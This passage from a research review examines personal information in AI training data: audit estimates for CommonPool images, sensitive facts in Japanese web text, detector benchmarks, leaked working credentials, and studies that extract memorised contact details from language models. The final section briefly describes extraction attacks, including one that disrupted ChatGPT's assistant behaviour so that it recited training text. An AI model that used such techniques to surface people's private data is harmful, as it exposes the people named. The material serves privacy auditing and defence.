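| Images from certified children's services | 315 in 12.8 million | 315,000 | 280,200–349,800 | 272,500–357,500 | 272,000–358,000 |
| Images with a real face and no blurring | 854 in 100,000 | 109.3 million | 102.0–116.6 million | 100.4–118.2 million | 100–119 million |

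In the first version, Hong and colleagues reported at least 142,000 résumés and 102 million unblurred faces, the lower ends of the uncorrected intervals. The counts of 168 and 854 were the same in both versions, so the correction alone lowered the figures to 136,000 and 100 million in the second.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. The search would miss résumés headed with just the person's name, most résumés in languages other than English, and any whose heading PaddleOCR misread. Hong and colleagues also found about 14,000 samples with résumé-related words in the caption, which they did not have time to check in full. If these contained confirmed résumés at the same rate as the 3,634 images they did check, they would add nearly 650,000 to the estimate for the whole corpus. The true rate may be much lower, since templates and advice articles have similar captions, but leaving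 these samples out could easily cause a larger error than sampling does.

Most of the 168 résumés included a phone number, an email address and an educational history. A physical address appeared on 112, though only 11 were explicitly home addresses. Some included a photograph, a date of birth or a passport number, and a few revealed a disability, a religion or a criminal record. Some also included other people's details, such as referees' contact information and the birth dates of the job seekers' children. India and the United States were the most common countries of residence.

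The estimate counts images, and the number of people could be much smaller. Four-fifths of the 168 images came from three Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare domains, which often hold copies of images first posted elsewhere. CommonPool's curators removed repeated link-caption pairs but did not compare the images at that step, so the same picture at two addresses counts twice. Hong and colleagues report that 20 of the 168 were duplicated across image-hosting sites. If they mean copies within their 0.1% sample, some résumés must have hundreds of copies in the full corpus, because an image with only ten copies would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of appearing in the sample twice.

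### Faces without blurring

CommonPool's download script blurs the faces that the curators detected with SCRFD, unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues looked for faces that SCRFD had missed by running Amazon's Rekognition on 100,000 random samples. Yang and colleagues had previously used Rekognition on ImageNet.

SCRFD detected at least one face in about 25,000 of the samples, and Rekognition in about 19,000. In 1,445 samples, Rekognition found a face but SCRFD found none. Hong and colleagues checked all 1,445 and found real human faces in 854 (59%), drawings or cartoons in 357, and false alarms in 234. The 854 are 0.854% of the sample, which corresponds to 109 million images in the full corpus.

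This count is a lower bound. It leaves out faces that both detectors missed, because no one reviewed them. It also leaves out images in which SCRFD found only some of the faces, such as a group photograph with nine blurred faces and one clear one.

Most of the missed faces are small, with bounding boxes under 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. It would be hard to recognise someone from so few pixels. The curators had shrunk each image to fit 224 by 224 pixels before running SCRFD, to save computing, so a face 20 pixels wide in an image 512 pixels wide would be reduced to about nine pixels. The missed faces also tended to be in darker images.

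But an image with a small face may also contain other information. Of the 854 images, 155 mentioned a location, 52 mentioned a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Hong and colleagues didn't scale up these figures, but doing so gives about 6.7 million images with an unblurred face and a name, and 6.1 million with an unblurred young child, each with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 9 million.

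### Checking the estimate against the curators' test

The curators had tested SCRFD and reported a precision of 75.87% and a recall of 90.53%. These rates allow a second estimate. SCRFD flagged 25% of the images in Hong and colleagues' sample, so 21% of images would contain real faces (25% × 0.7587 / 0.9053). SCRFD would miss 9.47% of those, or 2% of all images. That is about 250 million images, more than twice 109 million.

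The gap depends partly on what the curators counted. Gadre and colleagues inspected 3,293 random images and calculated the rates per image, not per face. They counted an image as a success only if the detector found every clearly visible face in it, and they did not count cartoons as faces. They also published the accuracy of both detectors, so readers can recover the image counts behind the percentages.

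| | SCRFD | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found all the clearly visible faces | 478 | 495 |
| Missed at least one | 50 | 33 |
| False alarm | 152 | 80 |
| Correctly found nothing | 2,613 | 2,685 |

Real faces appeared in 528 of the 3,293 images, or 16%. The estimate of 21% is too high because it combines a precision from one sample with a flag rate from another. SCRFD flagged at most 680 images in the curators' test, or 21%, but 25% of the later sample. This difference is too large to be due to chance, and neither paper explains it.

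A better estimate uses the curators' test alone. SCRFD failed on 50 of 3,293 images, which scales up to 194 million images, with a Wilson interval of 148 to 256 million. This is still well above Hong and colleagues' 109 million, but they counted only images in which SCRFD detected no faces. The curators' 50 failures also include images in which it detected some faces but missed others.

Hong and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how many more images contain faces that SCRFD missed. Rekognition detected more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 of their 100,000 samples, and they checked 1,445 of these. In the other 1,550 or so, SCRFD had found at least one face. If 59% of those also contained a real face that SCRFD had missed, the total would rise by about 118 million images to 227 million. That is within the curators' interval, so the two tests are compatible.

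Two other differences are harder to adjust for. The curators considered only clearly visible faces, while many of the 854 were tiny, which should make Hong and colleagues' figure higher by comparison. Rekognition also misses faces, which should make their figure lower. It failed on 33 images in the curators' test, so it could have caught anywhere from 17 to all 50 of SCRFD's failures, depending on how many images both failed on.

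The evidence suggests that roughly 100 to 119 million images have no blurring and contain a real face that Rekognition could find. If partly blurred images count too, the total is probably around 200 million.

### Identity documents and sensitive traits

Hong and colleagues found credit cards with names and security codes, American driving licences, Social Security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and some US states make these records public. The researchers traced a military document showing a Social Security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool links to a copy on a different site. Deleting the original would not have removed the copy from the corpus.

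The audit presents these documents as examples. It gives no count of them and no estimate for the full corpus, so any report that CommonPool contains hundreds of millions of identity documents misreads the audit. The only estimates above 100 million in either version are for unblurred faces and, in the first version, mentions of celebrities.

The raw detections also make such a number very unlikely. Presidio flagged government identity numbers in at most 6,900 samples and financial ones in at most 3,000. Even if every flag were correct and came from a separate identity document, the total for the full corpus would be 9.9 million. The true total could be higher, because Presidio would miss any document that PaddleOCR couldn't read. But even 200 million identity documents would require one in every 64 CommonPool images to show one.

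Hong and colleagues took samples in which Presidio had detected a name and searched them for words about religion, race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. They confirmed 22 samples that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, 42 to a religion and 81 to a race or ethnicity. Some of the people named were public figures whose race or religion is common knowledge. Others had spoken to a journalist. One of these was a high school student whose name and photograph appeared in an article about a queer event.

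Hong and colleagues call this search an initial exploration and don't extrapolate from it. If they confirmed every match their keywords could find, the 22 samples about sexual orientation would correspond to about 22,000 in the full corpus, with a Wilson interval of 15,000 to 33,000. The true number must be larger, since the search required a two-word name and an English keyword.

The blurring also missed some faces in these samples. Of the 142 separate samples with a sensitive trait, 139 showed a human face, and SCRFD had found no face in 20 of those. This 14% failure rate is higher than in the curators' test, although these images are not a random sample.

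### Children

Hong and colleagues looked for children's information in three ways. One was a keyword search of the captions, which turned up children's birth certificates and passports, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Many of these images came from news articles and blogs, whose publishers may have had the parents' permission for that one use.

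The second search used sites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as safe for children. It found 12,698 samples from 493 sites, and they contained almost no personal information. Most of the images showed toys or cartoons, and a third came from a forum for radio-controlled models.

The third search was for images from online services that have joined certification schemes to show that they comply with American limits on collecting data from children under 13. The sample had 315 images from 52 such services, which is the basis for the published estimate that 272,000 to 358,000 images come from these services. Hong and colleagues checked all 315 and found a child's face in 14, an adult's face in 20 and a name in 14. At that rate, about 14,000 of the estimated images would show a child's face.

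The face audit suggests that this is a tiny part of the total. It found 48 images of young children in 100,000 samples, which corresponds to about 6.1 million in all of CommonPool. That is more than 400 times as many, even though the audit counted only children whose faces SCRFD had missed. Most pictures of children evidently come from blogs, news sites and photo-sharing services, where adults post them, rather than from websites for children. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how many images in CommonPool show a child.

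### Locations in image files

Cameras and phones store details such as the time, the place and the owner's name in Exif tags, which are fields inside the image file. Many people don't realise that they share these details when they post a photograph. CommonPool's download script extracts the tags and saves them beside each image, and blurring a face leaves them unchanged.

About 102,000 of the images that Hong and colleagues downloaded had a location tag. The script had garbled the tags' contents, so they extracted the tags again for a random sample of 5,000 of these images. Of this sample, 28.6% had precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also had a full name in another tag, such as the one for the artist or the camera's owner.

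Hong and colleagues don't scale these percentages up to the full corpus. Doing so gives about 29 million images with precise coordinates, of which about 1.7 million also have a full name. The sampling error is small for the first figure and about 20% for the second. The main uncertainty is what the coordinates reveal, because they show where someone took the photograph, which could be a home or a famous bridge, and the audit didn't sort the locations by type. The name in the tag is also more likely to be the photographer's than the subject's.

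### Links that no longer load

CommonPool's curators kept only images they could download, so every link worked when they built the corpus. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample failed, which would be about 2.7 billion in the full corpus. The most common error was a missing page (35.4% of failures), followed by denied access (19.0%). Some of the images that returned a denied-access error still opened when the researchers visited them by hand, so those servers had probably blocked the script as a crawler. One site that supplied 0.4% of all the links now shows a login page.

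Failed links affect each estimate differently. Hong and colleagues could confirm a résumé only if its image loaded. They multiplied the 168 they found by 1,000, which estimates how many résumés were still available in April 2025. If résumés were equally common behind the failed links, the corpus originally had about 214,000. The right correction is probably smaller, because links with résumé-related captions failed much less often than average. Links whose captions mentioned Social Security numbers or credit cards failed slightly more often than average, so a 2025 count of those documents would understate the original number by slightly more than the overall failure rate suggests.

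The face estimate multiplies the rate of 0.854% by all 12.8 billion links, including those that no longer load. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 100,000 samples also included failed links. If not, the estimate for the original corpus is 109 million images, of which about 86 million would still be available. If so, Rekognition examined only about 78,600 images, and the estimate for the original corpus would be about 139 million.

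Scaling up to the failed links also assumes that faces were as common in those images as in the ones that loaded. Hong and colleagues could test this because the released table still includes SCRFD's results for the missing images. In random groups of 1,000, the images that loaded had 0.558 detected faces on average, compared with 0.587 for those that didn't. They report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), which can't be right for groups of this size. Because face counts are whole numbers, these averages imply a standard error of at least 0.022 for the difference, so a gap of 0.029 could easily be chance. There is no sign in these data that the failed links would change the face estimate much.

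### The stated limits and the curators' position

Hong and colleagues list several limits of their audit. Presidio and PaddleOCR produce both false positives and false negatives, and the manual checks remove only the false positives. The text searches focus on English. The small version may also represent rare or heavily duplicated images poorly. Hong and colleagues put more weight on the presence of personal information than on exact totals, partly because the presence of sensitive material alone can trigger some of the legal duties they discuss.

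Hong and colleagues also counted information that identifies someone whether or not it is private. This makes a large difference for names. They searched for about 48,000 well-known people and found at least one of them in 113,000 samples, with Donald Trump mentioned more than twice as often as anyone else. In the first version of the paper, they scaled this up to at least 112 million mentions of celebrities, but the revised version leaves out that estimate.

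According to Hong and colleagues, CommonPool's curators, Gadre and colleagues, warn in the documentation released with the corpus that it is highly likely to contain sensitive data. The curators intend the corpus for academic research and do not condone its use to train models for deployment. In their paper, they describe face blurring as an extra safeguard and acknowledge that an index of images from the public web can be problematic.

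The licence, which covers the table of links and captions, is less restrictive than the stated intention because it allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and smaller subsets, more than 2.2 million times. Some people who reported technical problems on the project's website said they were downloading the data for a company. It isn't clear whether any of them trained a commercial product on it, because developers rarely disclose their training data.

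## Medical and criminal histories, and working passwords

A detector can recognise a phone number from its digits, but a diagnosis is sensitive only if it belongs to an identifiable person. The detector therefore has to link the diagnosis to a specific person, not just find a name on the same page, because an article about breast cancer can name a surgeon and a hospital director without revealing anything about anyone's health. It also has to determine whether the person is real and alive.

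### A count in Japanese web text

Minamoto and colleagues searched a Japanese corpus drawn from Common Crawl for texts that reveal a sensitive fact about a named person. They didn't count texts that only hint at such a fact, for example by saying that someone borrowed a book about religion.

They started with a sample of 2.61 million texts, which averaged 2,474 characters, and narrowed it down in three steps.

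| Step | Texts left | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,610,000 | 100% |
| A name recogniser found a person's name | 1,060,000 | 41% |
| Two small language models both flagged the text | 2,373 | 0.09% |
| A larger language model confirmed it | 1,216 | 0.05% |

The two small models, Swallow (eight billion parameters) and Gemma (nine billion), did worse when they had to make the whole judgement at once, so the researchers split it into three questions: whether the text contained sensitive information, whether a name went with it, and whether that was the full name of a living person. From Gemma's results, they kept only texts flagged with a confidence of at least 0.8. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could make the judgement in one step. The researchers also told it to reject a text if the named person was only a doctor, professor or supporter of the person the information was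 about.

Medical histories (377 texts) and disabilities (316) made up more than half of the 1,216 texts. Another 261 concerned criminal records, criminal proceedings or victims of crime. Two annotators read all 954 of these texts and judged the model's labels correct for 90% of them on average. They agreed with each other on 93%, with a fairly good kappa of 0.61. When the model was wrong, the text usually contained a sensitive fact but didn't identify the person. Agreement was lowest for victims of crime, at 69%, partly because it is unclear whether the category covers wartime events or abuse that never became a criminal case.

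### Two estimates from the same study

Minamoto and colleagues wanted clean examples for training a classifier and did not estimate prevalence, but their figures allow two estimates. The simpler one is 0.047%, which is the 1,216 confirmed texts divided by the 2.61 million in the sample.

The second estimate uses an earlier stage. The researchers read 100 texts flagged by each small model, and by the two combined, to measure precision. They then multiplied precision by the number of flagged texts to get the expected counts.

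| Detector | Texts flagged | Precision | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, any confidence | 72,262 | 11% | 7,950 |
| Gemma, confidence of 0.8 or more | 15,722 | 16% | 2,520 |
| Swallow | 9,220 | 32% | 2,950 |
| Swallow and Gemma (0.8 or more) | 2,373 | 55% | 1,310 |

Gemma's expected count of 7,950 is 0.30% of the sample, more than six times the first estimate. Most of the gap comes from the confidence cut-off, which removed about two thirds of the correct texts but barely improved precision. Gemma's confidence therefore did not reliably indicate whether it was right. Requiring Swallow to agree then halved what was left. The larger model removed hardly any more, since it confirmed 51% of the final candidates, close to the 55% that human readers had found correct.

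The 0.05% figure is therefore best read as a minimum. It counts only the texts that all three models accepted, which suits a training set but leaves out most of the sensitive texts that Gemma found. The 0.30% figure is closer to what an auditor wants, but it is much less certain because its precision was estimated from 100 texts, of which 11 were correct. The Wilson interval for that precision is 6% to 19%, which puts the prevalence between 0.17% and 0.52%.

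Capture-recapture, the method applied earlier to the LAION hash lists, gives a figure in between. If Swallow and the high-confidence version of Gemma had found sensitive texts independently, their overlap would imply a total of about 5,700, or 0.22%. Both probably found the more obvious cases, which would make this estimate too low.

Even 0.30% leaves out whatever Gemma missed, as well as people whom a text identifies only by an address, an email address or a surname. Nobody read a sample of the million or so texts that had names but no flag from Gemma. If one in 200 of those contained sensitive information, the total would rise by about 60%.

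The full corpus has 184 million texts. At a rate of 0.047%, about 86,000 would contain sensitive information about a named person. At 0.30%, about 560,000 would, with a range of 320,000 to 950,000 from the uncertainty about precision alone. Both estimates assume the sample resembles the rest of the corpus, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers drew it. They also count texts, so an arrest report copied by ten news sites would count ten times. Many of the people are probably public figures or appear in the news. The paper's anonymised examples include a guitarist who announced a tumour and a chiropractor who was arrested.

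### Faster classifiers

Language models are too slow to run over the whole corpus, so Minamoto and colleagues trained faster classifiers on the 954 checked texts and 8,586 texts that both small models had rejected. They ran the classifiers on the 1.06 million texts with names, except the confirmed ones, and had two annotators read 50 detections for each of the three topics. The table shows the average of the two annotators' judgements, with gpt-oss-120b for comparison.

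| Classifier | Sensitive and about an identifiable person | Only related to the topic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVC (statistical) | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| LGBM (statistical) | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| ModernBERT (mid-sized language model) | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 21% | 9% |

All four recognise the topic well but differ in how well they can tell whether the text reveals something about a particular person. The words that influenced LGBM most included "hospital" and "cancer" for medical history and "arrest" and "trial" for crime. These words also appear in texts that reveal nothing about anyone. For disability, the most influential words included "sport" and "tournament".

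Based on the processing times given earlier, LGBM processes at least 266 texts per second on each processor core, while ModernBERT processes fewer than nine per second on each graphics processor. The researchers estimate that the statistical classifiers are roughly 4 to 50 times as fast as models of ModernBERT's type, even when comparing one core with one graphics processor. These speeds are approximate because the researchers had not optimised any of the models.

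In cross-validation, where the researchers trained on part of the labelled data and tested on the rest, ModernBERT had scored above 95% on every measure. They attribute the fall to 46% mainly to the difficulty of linking facts to people, and partly to how they chose the negative examples. The lower prevalence of sensitive texts may also account for much of the fall. One in ten of the labelled texts was sensitive, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the texts with names, if Gemma's expected count is about right. At that lower prevalence, a classifier with 95% precision and recall on the labelled data would have a precision of a little over one half, even if its error rates stayed the same.

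Combining SVC and LGBM raised recall to 91%, but this was measured only on texts that all three language models had already accepted. Those are probably the easy cases, and by Gemma's figures they make up about a sixth of the total. An auditor who used 91% to correct a count from the full corpus would almost certainly correct it by too little.

The precision of gpt-oss-120b also changed with the material, from 90% on texts that the small models had selected for it to 70% on the wider set. The model found real cases outside the original 1,216, which is direct evidence that the list was incomplete.

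### PIIBench and its labels

Published detectors scored very low on a recent benchmark. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten labelled datasets, mapped their labels to 48 types and tested eight detectors on 1,398 records with 3,383 labelled items. To count as correct, a detector had to mark exactly the right words and give them the right label. The best detector, Presidio, had a precision of 15% and a recall of 13%. Its F1, which combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.14.

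Of the items in the test, 39% are not personal information. About a quarter of all items are figures from company accounts, such as revenue and assets, because one of the ten datasets consists of American financial filings. The rest of the 39% are organisations, companies and miscellaneous names. Presidio found none of these, and also scored zero on addresses, times and usernames. Together, the types on which it scored zero make up almost half of the test.

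Removing the seven types would double Presidio's recall to 25% but raise its F1 only to about 0.19, because its precision would still be 15%. Of the roughly 2,800 items it marked, about 430 were correct.

Much of the low precision probably comes from merging the ten datasets. Each one labels only what its makers were interested in. The financial filings, for example, are full of dates, but their labels cover only accounting figures, so a correctly marked date counts as a false alarm. The label map also keeps "person" and "name" as separate types, and files gender, height and eye colour under "person". If a detector marks "Maria Lopez" as a person but the dataset labels her as a name, that counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

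Detectors did poorly even on the kind of text they were trained on, which counts against Jha's interpretation that they work only on such text. One detector had been trained on the financial filings themselves. Its recall of 2% amounts to about 72 items, so it found at most 8% of the 873 financial items in the test. Another, Piiranha, had been trained on a dataset that supplies nearly a quarter of the benchmark's records, and it found less than 4% of all items. Presidio's score of 0.13 on email addresses is also suspicious, because 99% of its email detections in C4 were correct.

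Incompatible labels and the strict matching rule therefore seem to explain a large part of the low scores, though the published results don't show exactly how much. Some of the failures may be real, especially on unusual names. Either way, a recall of 13% from this benchmark would be useless for correcting a count of email addresses in a web corpus.

### Newer detectors

Builders of training corpora have started to use language models for this work, but only on part of their data. Minamoto and colleagues note that the builders of Dolma 3, a successor to Dolma, ran a language model over subsets such as PDF documents to find personal information. This filter can also remove sensitive facts when they appear with identifying details. The builders of the Common Corpus, another open collection, used Presidio with extra patterns, a combination that detects only identifying details.

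Outside English, the evidence comes mostly from test sets like REDACT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better than Presidio on REDACT's most sensitive items, which suggests that a language model would work well as a second check on texts in many languages. Test sets don't show how common such items are on the web, because the number they include is a design choice.

A detector can work directly from an image's pixels, without first extracting text. *WEBPII* (Zhao, 2026) built 44,865 synthetic screenshots of online shops and trained such a detector on them. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and rewards boxes that overlap substantially with the right part of the page. The test used layouts from a shop the detector had not seen in training.

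| Method | Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, then Presidio | 0.18 | 1.3 seconds |
| Layout-aware model, then GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 2.9 seconds |
| Trained detector, small version | 0.75 | 0.02 seconds |
| Trained detector, large version | 0.84 | 0.31 seconds |

The weakest method is the same kind of pipeline that Hong and colleagues used on CommonPool, which is another reason to think their text searches missed a lot. But the trained detector has an easier task than an auditor does. Zhao gave it only two classes, text and product images. The text class includes product descriptions and order details as well as customers' names, so the detector can find what to black out on a shop's page but can't count the pages that show a customer's name.

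### Credentials and live checking

An auditor can test whether a password or an API key (a credential that lets a program use an online service) is real by checking with the service that issued it. The other types of personal and sensitive information in training corpora, such as the roughly 20 million phone numbers in C4, cannot be tested this way.

The usual tool is TruffleHog, an open-source scanner from Truffle Security. It searches for strings with a recognisable form, such as Amazon keys, which start with a fixed prefix, and then contacts the provider to check whether they work. For an Amazon key, it requests the identity of the account the key belongs to. A successful reply proves that the key works, and the check doesn't open any of the owner's files. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) uses TruffleHog in the same way on pages from the most visited websites.

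Truffle Security has scanned three large bodies of training material.

| | Common Crawl, December 2024 | Public datasets on Hugging Face | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 2.67 billion web pages | 187 million files | 224 million code repositories |
| Distinct working credentials | 11,908 | 221,303 | 543,699 |
| Where they appeared | 2.76 million pages | 6,003 datasets | 1.1 million places |
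| Results published | February 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |

In the first scan, counting pages gives a much larger total than counting distinct credentials. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page. A single key for Walk Score, a service that rates neighbourhoods for walking, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. About 0.1% of pages had a working credential, an average of more than 200 pages for each distinct credential.

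The scan doesn't fully support the title. Truffle Security had no access to DeepSeek's training data. It scanned the Common Crawl archive because DeepSeek, like many developers, trains on text from it. The scan also covered the raw server responses, including the HTML and JavaScript, where developers had left nearly 1,500 keys for the mailing service Mailchimp. Text corpora such as C4 keep the readable text of a page and discard most of its code, so they probably contain a much smaller share of these credentials.

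The Hugging Face scan covered every public dataset on the site, 7.6 petabytes in total. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes one key that belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies of it ended up in other datasets. Removing the key from the original dataset would have left all those copies in place.

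Hugging Face hosts many datasets that nobody uses for pretraining, such as test sets and small fine-tuning collections, so 221,303 is not a count for pretraining corpora. However, the datasets with Amazon keys are mostly snapshots of public code repackaged for training, according to Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*. Some of the same keys must therefore be in both Hugging Face and The Stack v3, so their totals can't be added together.

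### What a working credential reveals

A credential often belongs to a company or a project, so it isn't always personal information, but it may matter because of the data it gives access to. Ayrey reports that one of the keys gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. None of the detectors described so far could have found that information, because it was on a server and only the key was in the dataset. Truffle Security has withheld the details, so the estimate can't be checked for now.

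Most of the credentials give access to much less. The typical MongoDB database in the Hugging Face scan held 2.8 megabytes, and many of the databases had names like "test" or "myfirstdatabase". Some working keys are harmless by design, such as Google's keys for maps, which are meant to appear in web pages. But they have the same prefix as keys for Google's Gemini models, which can run up a bill for the owner. In the re-test of Amazon keys, 12% of the working user keys carried a restriction that Amazon applies after detecting a leak, but they still count as live because they pass the identity check.

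Truffle Security sells secret-scanning products and its posts also advertise them, so it has a reason to emphasise large totals and alarming cases. Its counts are more trustworthy than its interpretations, because the provider's server determines whether a key works and anyone can run the scanner on the same public data. For example, Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) charts working credentials rising from 3.7 per million files last changed in 2014 to 11.6 in 2025, under a heading that says leaks have never been denser. But owners have had eleven more years to cancel the keys from 2014, so the same pattern could appear even if developers had leaked keys at a constant rate.

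### What live checking misses

Testing each credential removes nearly all false positives, but it lowers recall because it misses every expired key. The size of this loss depends on the type of credential. Truffle Security re-tested 10,616 Amazon keys that had worked when it first found them over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. That figure excludes keys that their owners cancelled before the first test. Some Microsoft access tokens last only about ninety minutes, so a scan of an archived corpus will essentially never find a working one.

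Expired keys should still count for some purposes, because a model can memorise them as easily as working ones. Leon notes that strings resembling credentials but failing the test were far more common in Common Crawl than those that passed. So although a count of working credentials is a good measure of the immediate danger to their owners, it doesn't reliably show how many keys a model has seen.

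Other credentials have no recognisable form, or no provider that can be asked whether they work. One example is the secret a company uses to sign its own login tokens, which looks like any other random string and which only the company's own software checks. Truffle Security's *Scanning 1.2 Million DotNetFiddle Snippets for Secrets* gives some idea of how many such cases there are. On a public site for sharing short programs, TruffleHog found working credentials in 133 snippets. A separate search using text patterns and manual review found 192 snippets, only 39 of which TruffleHog had also found. If all of the others contained real credentials, live checking found fewer than half of the 286 known cases. The true share is probably higher, because some of the other credentials may no longer have worked, and the post doesn't report how many did. But one of them was a working signing key that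 would have let anyone log in to a company's support system as any user. The text patterns matched it, but the researcher labelled it an ordinary token during the manual review. Only a separate detector, which connects a key with the signing code elsewhere in the same file, identified it correctly.

Live checking also can't show what remains after a corpus is cleaned. The Stack v3 comes in two versions, and Truffle Security scanned the full one, which keeps the original file contents. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns that this version may contain credentials and recommends the other for training. To make that version, the builders removed near-duplicates and low-quality files and used a detector called StarPII to replace keys, passwords, names and email addresses with placeholders. Hugging Face describes the detection as imperfect.

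Even the labels used to train such a detector are incomplete. For a set of labelled code files from an earlier version of The Stack, Hugging Face reports a recall of 97% for email addresses but 86% for passwords and 78% for keys. If StarPII missed a similar share, about a fifth of the keys in the files kept for training would remain. That share can't be used to scale down the count of 543,699, because the training version has only about a seventh as much code as the full one, and the files left out include many of the long configuration files where developers tend to leave passwords.

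## From presence in the corpus to extraction from the model

A phone number in a training corpus reaches a model's users only if the model can reproduce it, and models reproduce only a small part of what they train on. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage exactly, and extraction is getting memorised text out by querying the model. Most of the evidence comes from models with open training data, because nobody can confirm that an output is training text without searching the corpus.

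### The first extraction studies

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce passages of its training data, including personal contact details, as *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) recounts. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that the amount of extractable text grew with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text in the training data and the length of the prompt. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, describe the growth as approximately log-linear, so each doubling of the number of copies, for example, adds about the same amount of extractable text.

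In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues also extracted training text from ChatGPT. Its developers had trained it to answer as an assistant, which made it much less likely to recite training text. When the researchers disrupted that behaviour, ChatGPT recited training text again, some of which contained personal information. That year, another team led by Carlini recovered near-exact copies of training images, including photographs of individual people, from image generators. For Stable Diffusion, the team searched among the images duplicated most often in the training data.

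### Repetition

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured how repetition in the training data affects whether models output real contact details. They used seven open models trained on the Pile, which includes a large collection of emails from the energy company Enron. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron emails that also appear in the Pile's copy, and counted how often each occurs there. They then checked 315,000 model outputs against this list. Some prompts contained only a blank email header, and others quoted the first twelve words of a real email.

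| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses | Recovered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 (0.2%) |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 (0.3%) |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 (0.3%) |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 (0.7%) |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 (2.5%) |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 (26.9%) |

The recovery rate for email addresses hardly changes up to 13 occurrences and then rises steeply. Addresses that occur 50 or more times make up 5% of the list and 65% of those recovered. For phone numbers, the rate rises from 1.4% for those that occur once to 26.3% for those that occur 46 or more times. The 1.4% may include some lucky guesses, because phone numbers in one office often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possibilities.

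Makhlouf and colleagues also show why outputs need checking. When they gave GPT-Neo-1.3B sentences likely to be followed by an email address, it produced an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses. Only 27 were on the list. That is a minimum, because others may be real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile, but a count based on format alone would mostly include addresses the model invented.

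Larger models generated more real addresses, and a larger share of the address-like strings they generated were real. With a blank email header as the prompt, the number of confirmed addresses per run rose from 6 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to 263 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. The share of address-like strings confirmed as real was 0.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 7.5% for GPT-J-6B, the largest model tested.

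### What Pythia reproduced

Subramani, Ghate and Diab tested whether six Pythia models would reproduce the 483 correct detections from the Pile. Each model was given up to 80 of the tokens before an item and then continued with its single most likely token at every step. The table gives the number of items reproduced exactly, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model size (parameters) | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 61) | Phone numbers with +1 (of 81) | All (of 483) |
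|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 13 (2.7%) |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 32 (6.6%) |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 40 (8.3%) |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 53 (11.0%) |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 62 (12.8%) |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 66 (13.7%) |

The published figure for the largest model is 13.6%, apparently because of rounding. That model's rate for email addresses is 19.6%, with a Wilson interval of 14.9% to 25.5%. The counts for email and IP addresses rise with model size only up to 2.8 billion parameters. The phone number counts are too small to show a trend.

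These rates are for models released in 2023 and trained on a corpus from 2020. They can't be applied to current models, which differ in size, training data and filtering.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab also report a similarity score that gives credit for partial matches. Email addresses averaged more than 0.3 out of 1 for every model, and all types together still averaged 0.34 for the largest model when it was given only ten tokens. They take this as a sign of rampant memorisation, but the score is weak evidence for that, and less informative than the exact matches, because common endings raise it. If the real address were ana.lopez@gmail.com, a model that wrote info@gmail.com would score 0.63 without recalling anything about Ana Lopez.

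### Recall or completion

A model's output can exactly match someone's personal information even if that information was not in its training data. For example, if a prompt names Maria Lopez and shows her employer's web address, a model could easily infer her email address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, a January 2026 study by Xiaoyu Luo and colleagues, tests how much apparent leakage comes from such hints.

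The study used three mGPT models trained on the multilingual web corpus mC4, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The researchers collected pages in 32 languages that contained a person's name, an email address and a phone number. They gave the models the 100 tokens before each item and counted a hit if the item appeared anywhere in the output. The largest model produced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%), which implies that the researchers tested roughly 50,000 of each.

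They then scored how much of each item appeared in the prompt. The basic score is the length of the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the item, divided by the length of the item. If a prompt contains a fax number with the same first eight digits as a ten-digit phone number, the score is 0.8. The email addresses that the largest model got right had an average score of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with a score below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a number that differed by only one or two digits.

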